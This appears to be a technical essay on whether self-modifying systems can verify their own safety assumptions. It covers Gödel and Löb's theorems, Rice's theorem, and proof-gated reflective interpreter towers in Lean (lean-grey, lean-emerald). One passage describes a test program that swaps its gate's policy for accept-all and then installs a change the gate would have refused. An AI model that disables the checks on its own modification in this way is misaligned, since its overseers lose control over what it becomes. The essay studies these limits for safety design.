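# Whether a self-modifying system can check its own safety assumptions

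## Four different claims about a safety assumption

A reflective system is a program, or an idealised reasoner, that can inspect and change the rules it follows. An interpreter (a program that executes other programs) is reflective if the code it executes can replace parts of the interpreter. A coding agent is reflective if it edits its own source code. Engineers learn little about the next version of such a system by testing the current one, because the next version may run on different rules. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove in advance that every version the system could turn itself into is safe.

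A theorem of this kind has the form "if A holds, the system stays safe however it changes itself." The usual proof is an induction on the number of changes. The starting version is safe, and every change has to pass a gate, a procedure that accepts or rejects proposed changes. The criterion it uses is called its policy. If the policy is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is safe, then a safe version can only change into another safe version, so every later version is safe. Here A is the soundness of the policy. The proof uses A without establishing it, so A is an external assumption, one supplied by whoever states the theorem.

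People make at least four different claims about a safety assumption. In the table, m is a system and A(m) is the assumption applied to it.

| Claim | Exact statement | What a proof of it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | For every m, if A(m) holds, m stays safe. | An argument such as the induction above |
| Necessity | Without A the theorem is false: some m lacks A(m) and becomes unsafe. | One worked counterexample |
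| Unverifiability | m cannot establish A(m) by its own means of proof, even where A(m) is true. | An argument about every proof open to m |
| Undecidability | No single algorithm answers "does A(m) hold?" correctly for every m. | An argument about every algorithm |

Necessity and unverifiability are the two claims that people confuse, perhaps because "the system rests on an assumption from outside" can mean either. Nada Amin (publishing as namin) distinguishes them in *lean-grey* (2026), a program that can rewrite its own interpreter under proof, and describes her result as "necessary conditions, not incompleteness". Neither claim implies the other, as two small invented programs show.

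### A needed assumption that sixteen lookups settle

Take a program with ten routines, numbered 0 to 9. One routine runs at a time, starting with routine 0, and the running routine may propose any other as its replacement. Routines 8 and 9 overwrite the user's files on some inputs; the other eight never do. The gate is a table of 100 entries, one for each pair of running routine and proposed routine, each either "accept" or "reject". The program counts as safe if neither 8 nor 9 ever runs.

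Let A be the assumption that "reject" stands in all sixteen entries that pair a running routine from 0 to 7 with a proposed 8 or 9. A is sufficient for the theorem, by the induction already given. A is also needed, because if the entry for (0, 9) were "accept" and routine 0 proposed routine 9, the user's files would be at risk one step later. A is easy to verify, since the program can look up the sixteen entries itself before it starts. If the program contains a theorem prover, a very weak theory of arithmetic is enough to turn the lookups into a formal proof. The same check works for every possible table, so A is decidable.

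A necessity result establishes only that some system without A goes wrong. Logicians would call A a necessary condition of safety only if every system without A went wrong, and the program shows that this stronger claim can be false. Suppose the entry for (3, 9) is "accept", all the other entries are correct, and no routine ever proposes routine 3. Then A is false of the program, but the program is still safe.

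### What a theory can express about its own proofs

An example in the other direction needs an assumption that a system provably cannot verify, which requires specifying the axioms and rules the system can use in proofs. A theory T is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, and the principle of induction. Robinson arithmetic (Q) is a much weaker theory without induction. It cannot prove many simple general laws, but it can reproduce any finite calculation.

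"T proves S" means that there is a proof of the sentence S from T's axioms. T is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, if PA is consistent, then adding the axiom "PA is inconsistent" produces a theory that is still consistent but not sound, because the new axiom is false.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to express facts about proofs as facts about numbers. Each sentence and each proof gets a code number. A computer can then decide whether n is the code number of a proof in T of the sentence with code number k, and the language of arithmetic has a formula for every relation that a computer can decide. Putting "there is an n such that" in front of the formula for this relation gives the provability predicate of T. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* uses the shorthand □S for this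 predicate applied to the code number of S, so □S is an arithmetical sentence expressing that T proves S.

We can use this shorthand to express the consistency of T as a single sentence, Con(T). Let ⊥ stand for a plainly refutable sentence such as 0 = 1. Then Con(T) is ¬□⊥, which means that no number codes a proof of ⊥.

Soundness does not fit into one sentence in the same way. Alfred Tarski proved that the language of T has no formula that defines truth for T's own sentences. Logicians therefore use a list, the reflection principle, with one line for each sentence S:

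□S → S

Each line □S → S means that if T proves S, then S. One may also restrict the list to sentences S of a given kind. When S is ⊥, the line is □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to Con(T), so the full list is at least as strong as consistency. A gate that accepts a change whenever T proves the change safe relies on lines of this form.

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, T does not prove Con(T) if four conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives these conditions. T must be consistent, and a machine must be able to tell which sentences are axioms of T. T must also contain enough arithmetic; the standard proofs need about as much as primitive recursive arithmetic, a theory between Q and PA in strength. Finally, the provability predicate in Con(T) must satisfy the three derivability conditions, which the proof of Löb's theorem below also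 uses.

The requirement on the provability predicate matters. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser devised a predicate on which a proof of S counts only if no proof of not-S has a smaller code number. If T is consistent, Rosser's predicate is true of exactly the same sentences as the ordinary one, yet T proves the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's predicate. The theorem therefore depends on how one expresses consistency, and to assess a claim that a system has proved its own consistency, one has to check which formula it proved. Some other theories escape the theorem by including less arithmetic, which limits what they can prove.

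Gödel's theorem is about theories, so it is relevant to a reflective system only to the extent that the system relies on proofs in a theory. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, an online research note, argues that the theorem does not apply directly to a language model, because a language model is not a set of axioms and has no well-defined consistency.

### An unprovable assumption that the system does not need

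In the next example, the ten-routine program has a correct table and a theorem prover for some theory T that meets Gödel's conditions. The prover runs in the background and logs every sentence it proves, but the gate never reads the log. The assumption is Con(T).

The program cannot prove Con(T) in T, by Gödel's theorem, but the safety theorem holds without Con(T) as a hypothesis. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so if someone had chosen an inconsistent T by mistake, the log would eventually include the sentence "routine 9 never overwrites a file", but the table would still reject routine 9.

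The answer changes if the log is connected to the gate, so that the gate ignores the table and accepts a routine as soon as T proves that the routine never overwrites a file. If T is inconsistent, the gate now accepts routine 9, so the safety theorem fails without Con(T). With Con(T), the theorem holds. If the sentence "this routine never overwrites a file" is false, some finite run of the routine refutes it, and T can reproduce that run. So if T proved the false sentence, it would also prove its negation and be inconsistent. In this design, Con(T) is both sufficient and necessary for safety, but T cannot prove it. The design determines whether safety needs Con(T), but doesn't affect whether T proves it.

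A common way to prove an unverifiability result for an assumption A other than Con(T) is to show that T proves A → Con(T). If T also proved A, it would prove Con(T), which a consistent T cannot do. A necessity result relies on a counterexample, a system that violates A and goes wrong. The counterexample doesn't show which sentences T proves, so it doesn't establish that A is unverifiable in T.

### Löb's theorem

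Gödel's theorem rules out one instance of the reflection principle, the one for ⊥. Löb's theorem settles all the others. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence that expresses its own provability in T. Martin Löb answered in *Solution of a problem of Leon Henkin* (1955) that it does. The general theorem now named after Löb came from an anonymous referee of the paper, who was Henkin himself, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

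The theorem: if T proves □S → S, then T proves S.

Its proof uses the three derivability conditions, for all sentences S and R.

- D1: if T proves S, then T proves □S.
- D2: T proves □(S → R) → (□S → □R).
- D3: T proves □S → □□S.

D1 holds because a proof of S has some code number, and T can reproduce the calculation that checks the proof. D2 holds because a proof of S → R, followed by a proof of S and then the line R, is a proof of R, and PA can carry out this reasoning about code numbers. Proving D3 means carrying out the argument for D1 inside T. For PA, this takes about a dozen tedious pages, which most textbooks skip.

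The proof also needs the diagonal lemma, Gödel's method for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any formula F(x), there is a sentence L such that T proves that L holds if and only if F holds of the code number of L. Suppose T proves □S → S, and let L be the sentence the lemma gives for the formula "if T proves x, then S". T then proves each of the following lines.

1. L ↔ (□L → S), by the diagonal lemma.
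2. L → (□L → S), one half of line 1.
3. □(L → (□L → S)), from line 2 by D1.
4. □L → □(□L → S), from line 3 by D2.
5. □L → (□□L → □S), from line 4 by D2.
6. □L → □□L, by D3.
7. □L → □S, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □S → S, the assumption.
9. □L → S, from lines 7 and 8.
10. L, from line 9 and the other half of line 1.
11. □L, from line 10 by D1.
12. S, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any sentence S. The assumption is first used at line 8, and the conclusion follows four steps later. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* compares the argument with Curry's paradox, which "proves" that Santa Claus exists from the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". Löb's proof uses "provable" in place of "true", which makes the reasoning valid.

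Gödel's second theorem follows from Löb's theorem. If T proves Con(T), then it proves □⊥ → ⊥, so it also proves ⊥ and is inconsistent. The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because a T that proves S also proves □S → S. T therefore proves the instance □S → S of the reflection principle exactly when it proves S.

This severely limits the proof-based gate. Its designer would like to prove in T that T's approval is reliable, meaning that for each routine, if T proves the routine safe, then it is safe. But T can prove this conditional for a given routine only if it already proves that routine safe. If T proved the conditional for routine 9, it would also prove the false sentence that routine 9 never overwrites a file, and so would be inconsistent. Only a theory that proves every routine safe, including the dangerous ones, can prove the conditional for all of them.

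### Rice's theorem and the single program

Undecidability concerns a whole class of systems. Rice (1953) announced in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* that "no nontrivial class is completely recursive". For programs, this result covers any property that depends only on what a program computes, not on how its text is written, and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can accept an arbitrary program as input, always halt, and always answer correctly whether the program has such a property.

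The proof shows that any such algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it ever returns the output "erase". To find out whether program a halts on input i, we can write a new program t that ignores its own input, runs a on i, discards the result and returns "erase". Program t returns "erase" if a halts on i, and never returns anything if a runs forever. The checker's verdict on t would therefore tell us whether a halts on i. For other properties, the construction needs a different last step.

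Rice's theorem rules out only an algorithm that answers the question correctly for every program. For any single program the answer is either yes or no, so either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. Finding out which may be hard or easy, but Rice's theorem does not rule out finding it for any particular program. A gate can also work within the theorem's limits by giving up some accuracy. It may reject every program that it cannot prove safe, which means also rejecting some harmless ones, or it may accept only programs in a restricted form that makes the check possible, as the type checkers of ordinary programming languages do.

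Logicians use "undecidable" in two senses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against mixing. A class of questions is undecidable if no algorithm answers them all, while a single sentence is undecidable in a theory T if T proves neither it nor its negation. The two senses are connected, because if a sound theory T proved either A(m) or its negation for every system m, an algorithm could decide A by generating T's proofs in order until it found a proof of one or the other. So if A is undecidable, every sound theory leaves the question open for at least one system, though a particular system may not be one of them.

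Consistency illustrates the difference between deciding every case and settling one. No algorithm can determine, for every theory, whether it is consistent. This follows from Alonzo Church's 1936 proof that no algorithm can decide which sentences are truths of first-order logic. Yet in the same year Gerhard Gentzen proved that PA is consistent, using a principle that cannot be proved in PA.

### What a self-certificate would be worth

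A reflective system's proof of its own reliability would be poor evidence, so an unverifiability result is less discouraging than it seems. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence it can express, including the sentence stating its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* concludes that even if a consistent theory could prove its own consistency, the proof would give no reason to believe that the theory is consistent.

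A small calculation supports this. The probability that T contains the self-certificate is 1 if T is inconsistent and at most 1 if T is consistent, so the certificate's existence alone can never raise the probability that T is consistent. If T has enough arithmetic and uses the ordinary provability predicate, the certificate lowers that probability, because by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent theory of that kind proves Con(T). T itself proves □Con(T) → □⊥, as carrying out the proof of Löb's theorem inside T with ⊥ for S shows.

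A theory can also prove its own inconsistency when it is in fact consistent. PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves its own inconsistency, since any contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in the enlarged theory. But if PA is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, and what it proves about itself is false. Self-reports can also mislead outside logic. For example, a gate that accepts every proposal would also accept a proposal to certify the gate.

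Evidence that counts has to start from something other than T, and this is where Gödel's theorem is most limiting. David Hilbert had hoped to justify strong theories in a weak one that nobody doubts, a theory of finite strings of symbols. ZFC, the set theory in which one can formalise most of mathematics, proves everything a weaker theory proves, under a suitable translation. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove Con(ZFC), so no weaker theory does either.

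A stronger theory can easily prove that ZFC is consistent. If Con(ZFC) is added to ZFC as an axiom, the proof takes one line, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts ZFC, and the enlarged theory cannot prove its own consistency either. Gentzen's consistency proof for PA is more useful. It adds a form of induction along an ordering longer than that of the natural numbers, restricted to a concrete, well-understood case that even some constructivists, who are wary of set theory, accept. Readers learn something about PA from the proof if they have grounds for this principle beyond the axioms of PA, but not otherwise.

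## A program that rewrites its own interpreter under proof

*lean-grey*, by namin, has the same structure as the ten-routine program, with a gate and a safety theorem that assumes the gate's policies are sound. But a program in lean-grey changes part of the interpreter that runs it, so after an accepted change the same line of code can give a different result.

### Towers of interpreters

An interpreter is a program, so another interpreter can run it, and a third can run the second. A reflective tower is an infinite stack of such interpreters that the programmer can access. The user's program sits at level 0, level 1 interprets level 0, level 2 interprets level 1, and so on. Amin's *Collapsing a Reflective Tower* describes the language Black in these terms. Black's interpreters are meta-circular (each is written in the language it interprets), and a user's program can access and modify any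 of them while it runs. No computer can hold infinitely many interpreters, but an untouched level behaves in the default way, so Black creates a level only when a program first accesses it.

Black's interpreter consists of functions such as base-eval, which evaluates an expression, and base-apply, which carries out a call by applying an operator to its arguments. At level 1, these functions are ordinary variables. A level-0 program can access them with (em e), short for "exec at metalevel", which runs the expression e at level 1. If e assigns a new function to base-apply, every later call at level 0 goes through the new function. The nested form (em (em e)) runs e at level 2, where it can change how level 1 handles its calls.

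Brian Cantwell Smith developed 3-LISP, the first in this line of languages, in the early 1980s. Daniel Friedman and Mitchell Wand followed with Brown in 1984, Olivier Danvy and Karoline Malmkjær with Blond in 1988, and Kenichi Asai, Satoshi Matsuoka and Akinori Yonezawa with Black in 1996. *Collapsing Towers of Interpreters* (Amin and Rompf, 2018) added Purple and showed how to compile programs whose users have changed the rules of the language.

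### Why these languages resisted reasoning

Programmers and compilers rely on equations between expressions when they simplify code. For example, ((λx.x) 0) and 0 both evaluate to 0, because λx.x is the function that returns its argument unchanged. In most languages, either expression can replace the other anywhere in a program.

In 1998 Wand showed that few equivalences between expressions hold once programs can examine source code. He studied fexprs, operators that receive their operands as unevaluated source expressions. A fexpr that counts the symbols in its operand returns a larger number for ((λx.x) 0) than for 0, though both evaluate to 0, so a compiler that replaces one with the other can change the program's result. Fexprs can distinguish any two expressions unless they differ only in the names of bound variables, as λx.x and λy.y do. Logicians call such expressions alpha-equivalent,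 and Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes Wand's result as a collapse of equational reasoning to alpha-equivalence.

She also limits the result to "one (syntactic) setting". Wand's calculus treats every piece of source as something to evaluate. A calculus that marks which subexpressions the interpreter should evaluate has useful equations again, though they relate expressions that no programmer can write in the source language. Wand's result also covers only equations that hold in every context. One can still prove things about a particular program, or prove that a change to the interpreter preserves some property weaker than full interchangeability, and Amin's proposal depends on proofs of this kind.

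### Substrate, gate and proposer

Amin illustrates reflection's second problem with Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko (1983), whose heuristics produced new heuristics with no guarantee that the new ones were sound. She thinks that with both Eurisko and the towers, nobody had a practical way to check the changes. She thinks this has changed because of two developments. Proof assistants now make it practical for a small trusted program to check evidence produced by an untrusted one, and large language models can propose modifications together with proofs about them.

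Her scheme divides a self-modifying system into three parts. The substrate is the part that changes, such as an interpreter. The proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search procedure, suggests a change and supplies evidence for it. The gate checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change. The evidence might be the record of a sandboxed trial run, a type derivation or a formal proof, depending on what the gate requires.

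Amin distinguishes the gate's policy, a condition on each change, from the guarantee, a property of the whole system after any number of changes. Deriving the guarantee from the policy requires a theorem, and external assumptions enter at this step. She also asks whether each system can modify its own gate. In the tower she describes, every boundary between two levels has a gate whose policy is stored in the level above. A program can change that policy only through the gate one level higher. The scheme also covers substrates other than interpreters, such as the growing set of axioms in *climber*, another of her programs.

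### Rules, policies and a first run

lean-grey is a simplified model of such a tower in Lean, a proof assistant. People write definitions and proofs in Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks the proofs. Lean lets its users postpone a proof with the placeholder "sorry". According to namin, lean-grey's tower contains no such gaps.

Each level of the tower has two components. Its rule determines how the level below carries out calls, and its policy determines which changes to the rule it accepts. Programs have three forms for reflection:

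- (em e) runs e one level up.
- (install n) looks up entry n in a table of modifications and, if the current level's policy accepts it, applies it to the current level's rule.
- (installPolicy n) replaces the current level's policy with entry n of a table of policies.

A program in lean-grey picks a modification by number from a prepared table and can't write a rule of its own. Each entry has a guard, which tests whether the modification applies to a given call, and a handler, which computes the result if it does. Otherwise the call goes to the old rule. Black accepts arbitrary code instead of a table entry, and namin lists richer modifications among the open tasks.

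Her example, multn, comes from Black. Lisp puts the operator first, so (+ 1 2) adds 1 and 2. The expression (2 3 4) applies the number 2 to the arguments 3 and 4, which fails at first because 2 is not a function. With multn, applying a number means multiplying it by the arguments.

1. Level 0 evaluates (em (install 0)), and evaluation moves up to level 1.
2. Level 1's policy examines entry 0 of the table, multn, and accepts it.
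3. Level 1's rule is now: if the operator is a number, multiply; otherwise use the old rule.
4. Level 0 evaluates (2 3 4). Level 1's rule handles the call, the guard matches, and the result is 24.
5. Level 0 evaluates (+ 1 2). The operator is not a number, so the old rule handles the call and gives 3 as before.

If the program had used (em (em (install 0))), it would have modified level 2. Level 1's own calls would then treat numbers as multipliers, but level 0 would still fail on (2 3 4).

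A change from rule r to rule r′ is a conservative extension, written r ⊑ r′, if every call that succeeds under r also succeeds under r′ with the same result. The multn change is conservative because every call that worked before it still gives the same result.

lean-grey's theorem guarantees safety only in this sense, which is narrower than the everyday one. A modification that made (2 3 4) return 25 would also be conservative. If a tower like this controlled real files, so would a modification that deleted a file whenever a program applied a number, since that call used to fail and conservativeness puts no condition on calls that used to fail. Whether conservative changes are harmless depends on what the old failures were protecting.

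### SafeEvolution

A policy is sound for a rule r if r ⊑ m(r) for every modification m that the policy accepts, where m(r) is the rule after the modification. A policy is universally sound if it is sound for every rule.

The word "universally" is needed because rules change. An invented modification, addn, makes the application of a number mean addition, so that (2 3 4) gives 9. Addn is conservative over the original rule, under which (2 3 4) fails. It isn't conservative over the rule that multn leaves behind, because it changes the result from 24 to 9. A policy that compared each proposal with the original rule would accept both modifications. It would be sound for the original rule but unsound once multn had changed that rule.

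The simplest universally sound policy is rejectAll, which accepts no modifications. A more useful policy, which namin takes from the Black file assume.blk, accepts a modification only if its guard never matches a call that the current rule can already handle. She proves this disjoint-guard policy sound and separately proves that multn's guard is disjoint from the standard rule. She also notes that true disjointness concerns every possible call and that no algorithm can decide it in general. A computer can check a guard against a finite list of witnesses, but that check can miss an overlap.

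SafeEvolution is the hypothesis that every policy in the tower, at every level, and every policy in the policy table is universally sound. The main theorem, `eval_tower_conservative`, states:

If SafeEvolution holds for a tower t, and a program that starts from t finishes with a value and a new tower t′, then t′ is a conservative extension of t, and SafeEvolution holds for t′.

The program may use em, install and installPolicy at any depth. Because Lean needs a function that always halts, the evaluator takes an extra numerical argument, its fuel, and stops early if the fuel runs out. The theorem holds for every amount of fuel but covers only runs that finish.

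The reasoning is, in outline, the induction from the previous section. Because the relation ⊑ is transitive, a sequence of changes is conservative if each step is. Universal soundness guarantees that each step is conservative, whatever rule the earlier steps have produced. Two lemmas complete the argument by showing that the policies stay universally sound.

The lemma `install_safe` covers changes to rules. Installing a modification doesn't change any policy, and because the policies are sound for any rule, they are sound for the new one. If SafeEvolution required soundness only for the current rules, someone would have to prove it again after every installation. The lemma `installPolicy_safe` covers changes to policies. If the new policy is universally sound, SafeEvolution still holds after the replacement. Because the theorem's conclusion includes its own hypothesis for t′, the theorem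 applies again to each program that follows.

SafeEvolution includes the policies in the table as well as those in force because a program can replace the policy in force with one from the table. One of namin's tests shows this. The tower starts with the policy rejectAll. The program evaluates (em (installPolicy 0)), which successfully replaces rejectAll with entry 0 of the policy table, acceptAll, which accepts every modification. Then (em (install 0)) succeeds too, and (2 3 4) gives 24. The level-0 program has switched off the gate on its own interpreter and installed a change that the gate would have refused.

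The change happened to be harmless, but the safety theorem doesn't cover this run, because acceptAll is not universally sound and its presence in the table violates SafeEvolution. namin calls the tower's governance "self-sustaining under reflective modification". That is true in the sense of `installPolicy_safe`, but the lemma assumes the new policy is sound, and the policy in force did not block its own replacement. In this model, the person who fills the policy table decides which policies a program can bring into force. Amin's paper describes a stricter arrangement that also gates policy changes.

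### What badMod proves

namin proves in `safeEvolution_necessary` that the theorem does not hold without SafeEvolution. The counterexample is a modification called badMod, which overwrites the primitive operations with 0, so (+ 1 2) no longer gives 3. Under the policy acceptAll, the program (em (install 0)) installs badMod, and the new tower is not a conservative extension of the old one. Two supporting lemmas prove that badMod is not conservative and that acceptAll is not universally sound.

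She calls the theorem "the converse of tower safety" and explains it as the claim that, without SafeEvolution, some programs break conservative extension. As with the ten-routine program's table, the counterexample shows only that this happens in some tower that violates SafeEvolution. The logical converse would be that every such tower has a program that breaks conservative extension, which is false.

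For example, suppose every level of a tower has the original rule and the policy acceptAll, and the table of modifications contains only multn. SafeEvolution fails because it depends on everything the policies would accept, including modifications that no one offers them. But a program can install only multn, and no call that used to work changes its result, no matter how many times or at how many levels the program installs it.

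This tower may be safe only until somebody adds badMod to the table, but another tower can violate SafeEvolution and remain safe under every possible table of modifications. Suppose every level starts with the original rule, and every policy, including those in the policy table, accepts addn and rejects everything else. These policies are not universally sound, because addn would change 24 to 9 over multn's rule. But multn's rule never arises in this tower because the policies reject multn, so a program can only make numbers add, whatever the table contains.

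So a weaker hypothesis would be enough for safety, namely that r ⊑ m(r) whenever r is a rule that can actually arise and m is a modification from the table that a policy then in force would accept. But somebody would have to work out which rules can arise, and do it again each time the table grows. SafeEvolution is stronger than safety requires, but once it holds, no program can invalidate it. That seems a good trade-off for a designer, though it means that finding an unsound policy in a tower doesn't show that the tower is dangerous.

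badMod may look like a trivial counterexample, since nobody expects a gate that accepts everything to keep a system safe. It does settle one point about the design. Every modification in lean-grey has to consist of a guard and a handler, and one might have suspected that this restriction alone prevents damage. badMod obeys the restriction and still breaks addition, so the policies are doing real work.

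Another design might not need assumptions about policies. Suppose the old rule always tried a call first and the handler ran only if the old rule failed. Every modification would then be conservative by construction, provided that programs cannot detect a failure and act on it, and that the interpreter can tell a failed call from one that is still running. The theorem would hold under acceptAll, with no hypothesis about policies. As with Con(T) in the ten-routine program, the need for the assumption comes from how the system uses its gate.

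As namin acknowledges, badMod does not settle whether a program in the tower could verify SafeEvolution for itself. She still lists proving that no program can as an open problem.

### A gate that demands a proof of each change

Amin has also built a tower, *lean-emerald*, that needs no hypothesis about the soundness of its policies. *lean-emerald* reworks an earlier program, lean-sage, in about 3,600 lines instead of 19,000. Much of the reduction comes from a simpler memory model, in which a function stores copies of the values it uses and each level has just one cell for its call handler and one for its policy.

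The gate in lean-emerald has a list of approved modifications, each pairing a new call handler with a Lean proof that it conservatively extends the original one. For multn, the proof shows that every call the original handler can carry out at level 0 gives the same result with multn in place. Lean's kernel checks these proofs when the library is built, so an entry with a faulty proof is never added. At run time, the gate only compares a proposed handler with those on the list and rejects it if none match.

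With multn on the list, a program can install it, and (2 3 4) then gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate refuses multn if the list is empty, even though multn is still conservative. A refusal may therefore mean only that nobody has supplied a proof, not that the change would do damage.

Another test uses a wrapper that doubles every numerical result. If the gate accepts everything, a program can install multn and then the wrapper, after which (2 3 4) gives 48 and (+ 1 2) gives 6. If only multn is on the list, the gate rejects the wrapper. The wrapper can't be honestly added to the list unless Lean's logic is unsound, because its certificate would have to prove the false claim that (+ 1 2) gives the same result before and after the change.

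The main theorem of lean-emerald, `jointInv`, covers any list of approvals and any state that programs can reach. If every level's call handler conservatively extends the original handler at the start, every level's handler still does so afterwards. A separate lemma proves the starting condition for the initial tower, and no assumption about policies remains. The soundness of the gate is a hypothesis in lean-grey, but in lean-emerald it follows from how the list is constructed, because every well-formed entry must include a proof.

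A further theorem extends the guarantee from single calls to whole programs. If a program succeeds in the original tower, it succeeds with the same value in the modified one, provided it contains no instructions that alter the tower. The theorem does not cover programs that modify their interpreter, though `jointInv` still protects the call handlers they leave behind.

namin returns to Wand's problem as well. She proves that ((λx.x) 0) and 0 evaluate to the same value in the initial tower whatever the gate, and more generally that the value of any expression without reflective instructions doesn't depend on the gate. These theorems are compatible with Wand's, which is about swapping expressions in every context, including contexts that examine source code. They are also less surprising than they may look, since an expression that never proposes a change gives the gate nothing to decide.

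lean-emerald and lean-grey also differ in what they compare a change with. lean-grey compares the tower after a run with the tower just before it. lean-emerald always goes back to the original interpreter. The invented modification addn shows how far apart these standards are.

| Change | (2 3 4) | (+ 1 2) | Conservative over the original? | Conservative over the state just before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
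| multn, on the original tower | fails, then 24 | 3, then 3 | Yes | Yes |
| addn, after multn | 24, then 9 | 3, then 3 | Yes | No |
| doubling, after multn | 24, then 48 | 3, then 6 | No | No |

A user could write a valid certificate for addn, and lean-emerald's gate would let addn replace multn. Programs that relied on getting 24 would get 9, and the theorem would still hold. lean-emerald protects the original language but not features added later. This is a serious gap for a system that is supposed to improve itself over many steps, because most of what its users depend on may eventually be additions. lean-grey's standard protects additions too, but its policies must meet a stronger requirement.

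### What remains to be trusted

The lean-emerald system depends on more than the kernel, although Amin writes that in a system of this kind "only the mechanical kernel remains trusted". The kernel does matter, because a bug that let it accept a false proof could allow someone to get badMod or the doubling wrapper onto the list. Proof assistants face a version of the self-checking problem themselves.

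The guarantee depends on whoever starts the tower, because the caller passes the gate to the evaluator as a parameter, and the same evaluator also runs with a gate that accepts everything. `jointInv` covers only runs with the proof-based gate. A running program cannot add entries to the list, which makes the gate in lean-emerald closer to a fixed checkpoint than to the gates in Amin's paper, whose policies the tower can revise. The guarantee also depends on the compiled program that carries out the tests, because the proofs cover the definitions in Lean, not the machine code that Lean's compiler makes from them.

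Finally, the kernel checks only that a proof establishes its statement, so people have to check the definitions to make sure the statement means what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives a two-line example. The first line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves a theorem that Lean displays as 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel has made no error, since 1 times 0 is 0, and Rute reports that the officially supported checking tools don't catch the trick. In lean-emerald, the definitions that need careful human review are those of the evaluator and conservative extension. If the definition of conservative extension omitted calls with more than two arguments, for example, a modification could change the result of every such call and still have a valid certificate.

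## Whether the tower could check its own policies

A lean-grey tower is safe if SafeEvolution holds, meaning that all its policies are universally sound. So far, only the tower's builder can say whether they are. namin would like to prove that "no program in the tower can verify SafeEvolution for itself". She lists this as an open problem because the theorem needs a definition of what a program in the tower can verify, which lean-grey lacks.

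### What verifying a claim could mean

For a single tower, returning "true" exactly when SafeEvolution holds is too weak a test of whether a lean-grey program verifies SafeEvolution. If SafeEvolution holds in that tower, a program that always returns "true" would pass without checking anything. The test could instead require one program to answer correctly for every tower. Whether such a program exists is a decidability question, and a negative answer would leave open whether any particular tower can verify SafeEvolution for itself.

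Defining verification in terms of proofs avoids both problems. A program verifies a claim by producing a proof of it in a fixed theory T that meets the conditions of Gödel's second theorem. Stating SafeEvolution in T requires every rule, modification and policy to have a finite description, and so a code number. The tower's language would also have to let programs handle proofs as data.

Under this definition, namin's statement is false for some towers. If every policy in force and in the policy table is rejectAll, every policy is sound because none accepts anything. T can prove this in a few lines, and a program that prints the proof has verified SafeEvolution for its own tower. So the theorem can hold only for towers with certain kinds of policy.

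### A policy that accepts proofs

The argument in this subsection, which is not namin's, applies the theorems of Gödel and Löb to an invented policy, prove-T. This policy accepts any change that comes with a proof in T that the change is safe.

A program that proposes a modification m at a level with rule r must attach a number p. prove-T accepts m if p codes a T-proof of the sentence C(r, m), which expresses that m(r) is a conservative extension of r. Checking a given proof is mechanical, so a computer can run this policy. It is universally sound if, for all r and m:

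If T proves C(r, m), then C(r, m) is true.

This is a reflection principle for T. Local reflection is the list of lines □S → S, one for each sentence S. Uniform reflection is stronger, because each of its lines covers all values of a variable at once. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) defines it as the scheme ∀x (□φ(x) → φ(x)), with one line for each arithmetical formula φ. The soundness of prove-T is the line for the formula C.

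Now let B be the sentence C(r, badMod), where r is the standard rule and badMod is the modification that overwrites the primitive operations with 0. If T proved that prove-T is universally sound, it would prove each of these lines:

1. □B → B, which is the soundness claim for badMod.
2. ¬B, because T can reproduce the two short runs in which (+ 1 2) gives 3 under the standard rule and 0 after badMod.
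3. ¬□B, from lines 1 and 2.
4. □⊥ → □B, because a theory that proves a contradiction proves everything, and T can prove this about itself.
5. ¬□⊥, from lines 3 and 4.

Line 5 is Con(T), which a consistent T cannot prove. Löb's theorem gives a shorter proof, already used for routine 9. The longer proof also shows that the soundness of prove-T implies Con(T), so no assumption weaker than Con(T) could establish that soundness.

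If prove-T is in force at some level or is in the policy table, a consistent T can't prove SafeEvolution, even though SafeEvolution is true if T and the other policies are sound. For the same reason, an agent can't approve a successor that reasons in the agent's own theory.

prove-T may still be a good policy. As long as T is consistent, the policy refuses badMod, because T refutes B. T can also confirm each acceptance separately. For any particular number p, T proves "if p codes a T-proof of C(r, m), then C(r, m)". If p does code such a proof, T proves C(r, m), and if it doesn't, T can calculate that it doesn't. The logician Sergei Artemov calls this form explicit reflection. T fails only to prove the general statement about all p. Amin asks for a theory of which substrates and gates are "inherently incompatible", but prove-T and the tower are compatible in operation. Only the certificate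 is missing.

Con(T) is necessary for prove-T to be sound, but it isn't always sufficient. Suppose handlers can be arbitrary programs, as in Black, and T is PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent if PA is. Suppose also that a modification makes the tower search for a contradiction in PA before each addition and then add as usual. T proves that the search always ends and that every sum is the same as before, so prove-T accepts the modification. But the search never ends, so the tower can no longer add. The policy is therefore sound only if the programs that T proves to halt actually do. If guards and handlers always halt, consistency is enough, because for every change that isn't conservative, a finite calculation shows that it isn't.

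### Why Lean can certify lean-emerald's gate

lean-emerald looks like a counterexample, because namin proves in Lean that its gate, which accepts only modifications with a Lean proof, keeps every reachable tower conservative.

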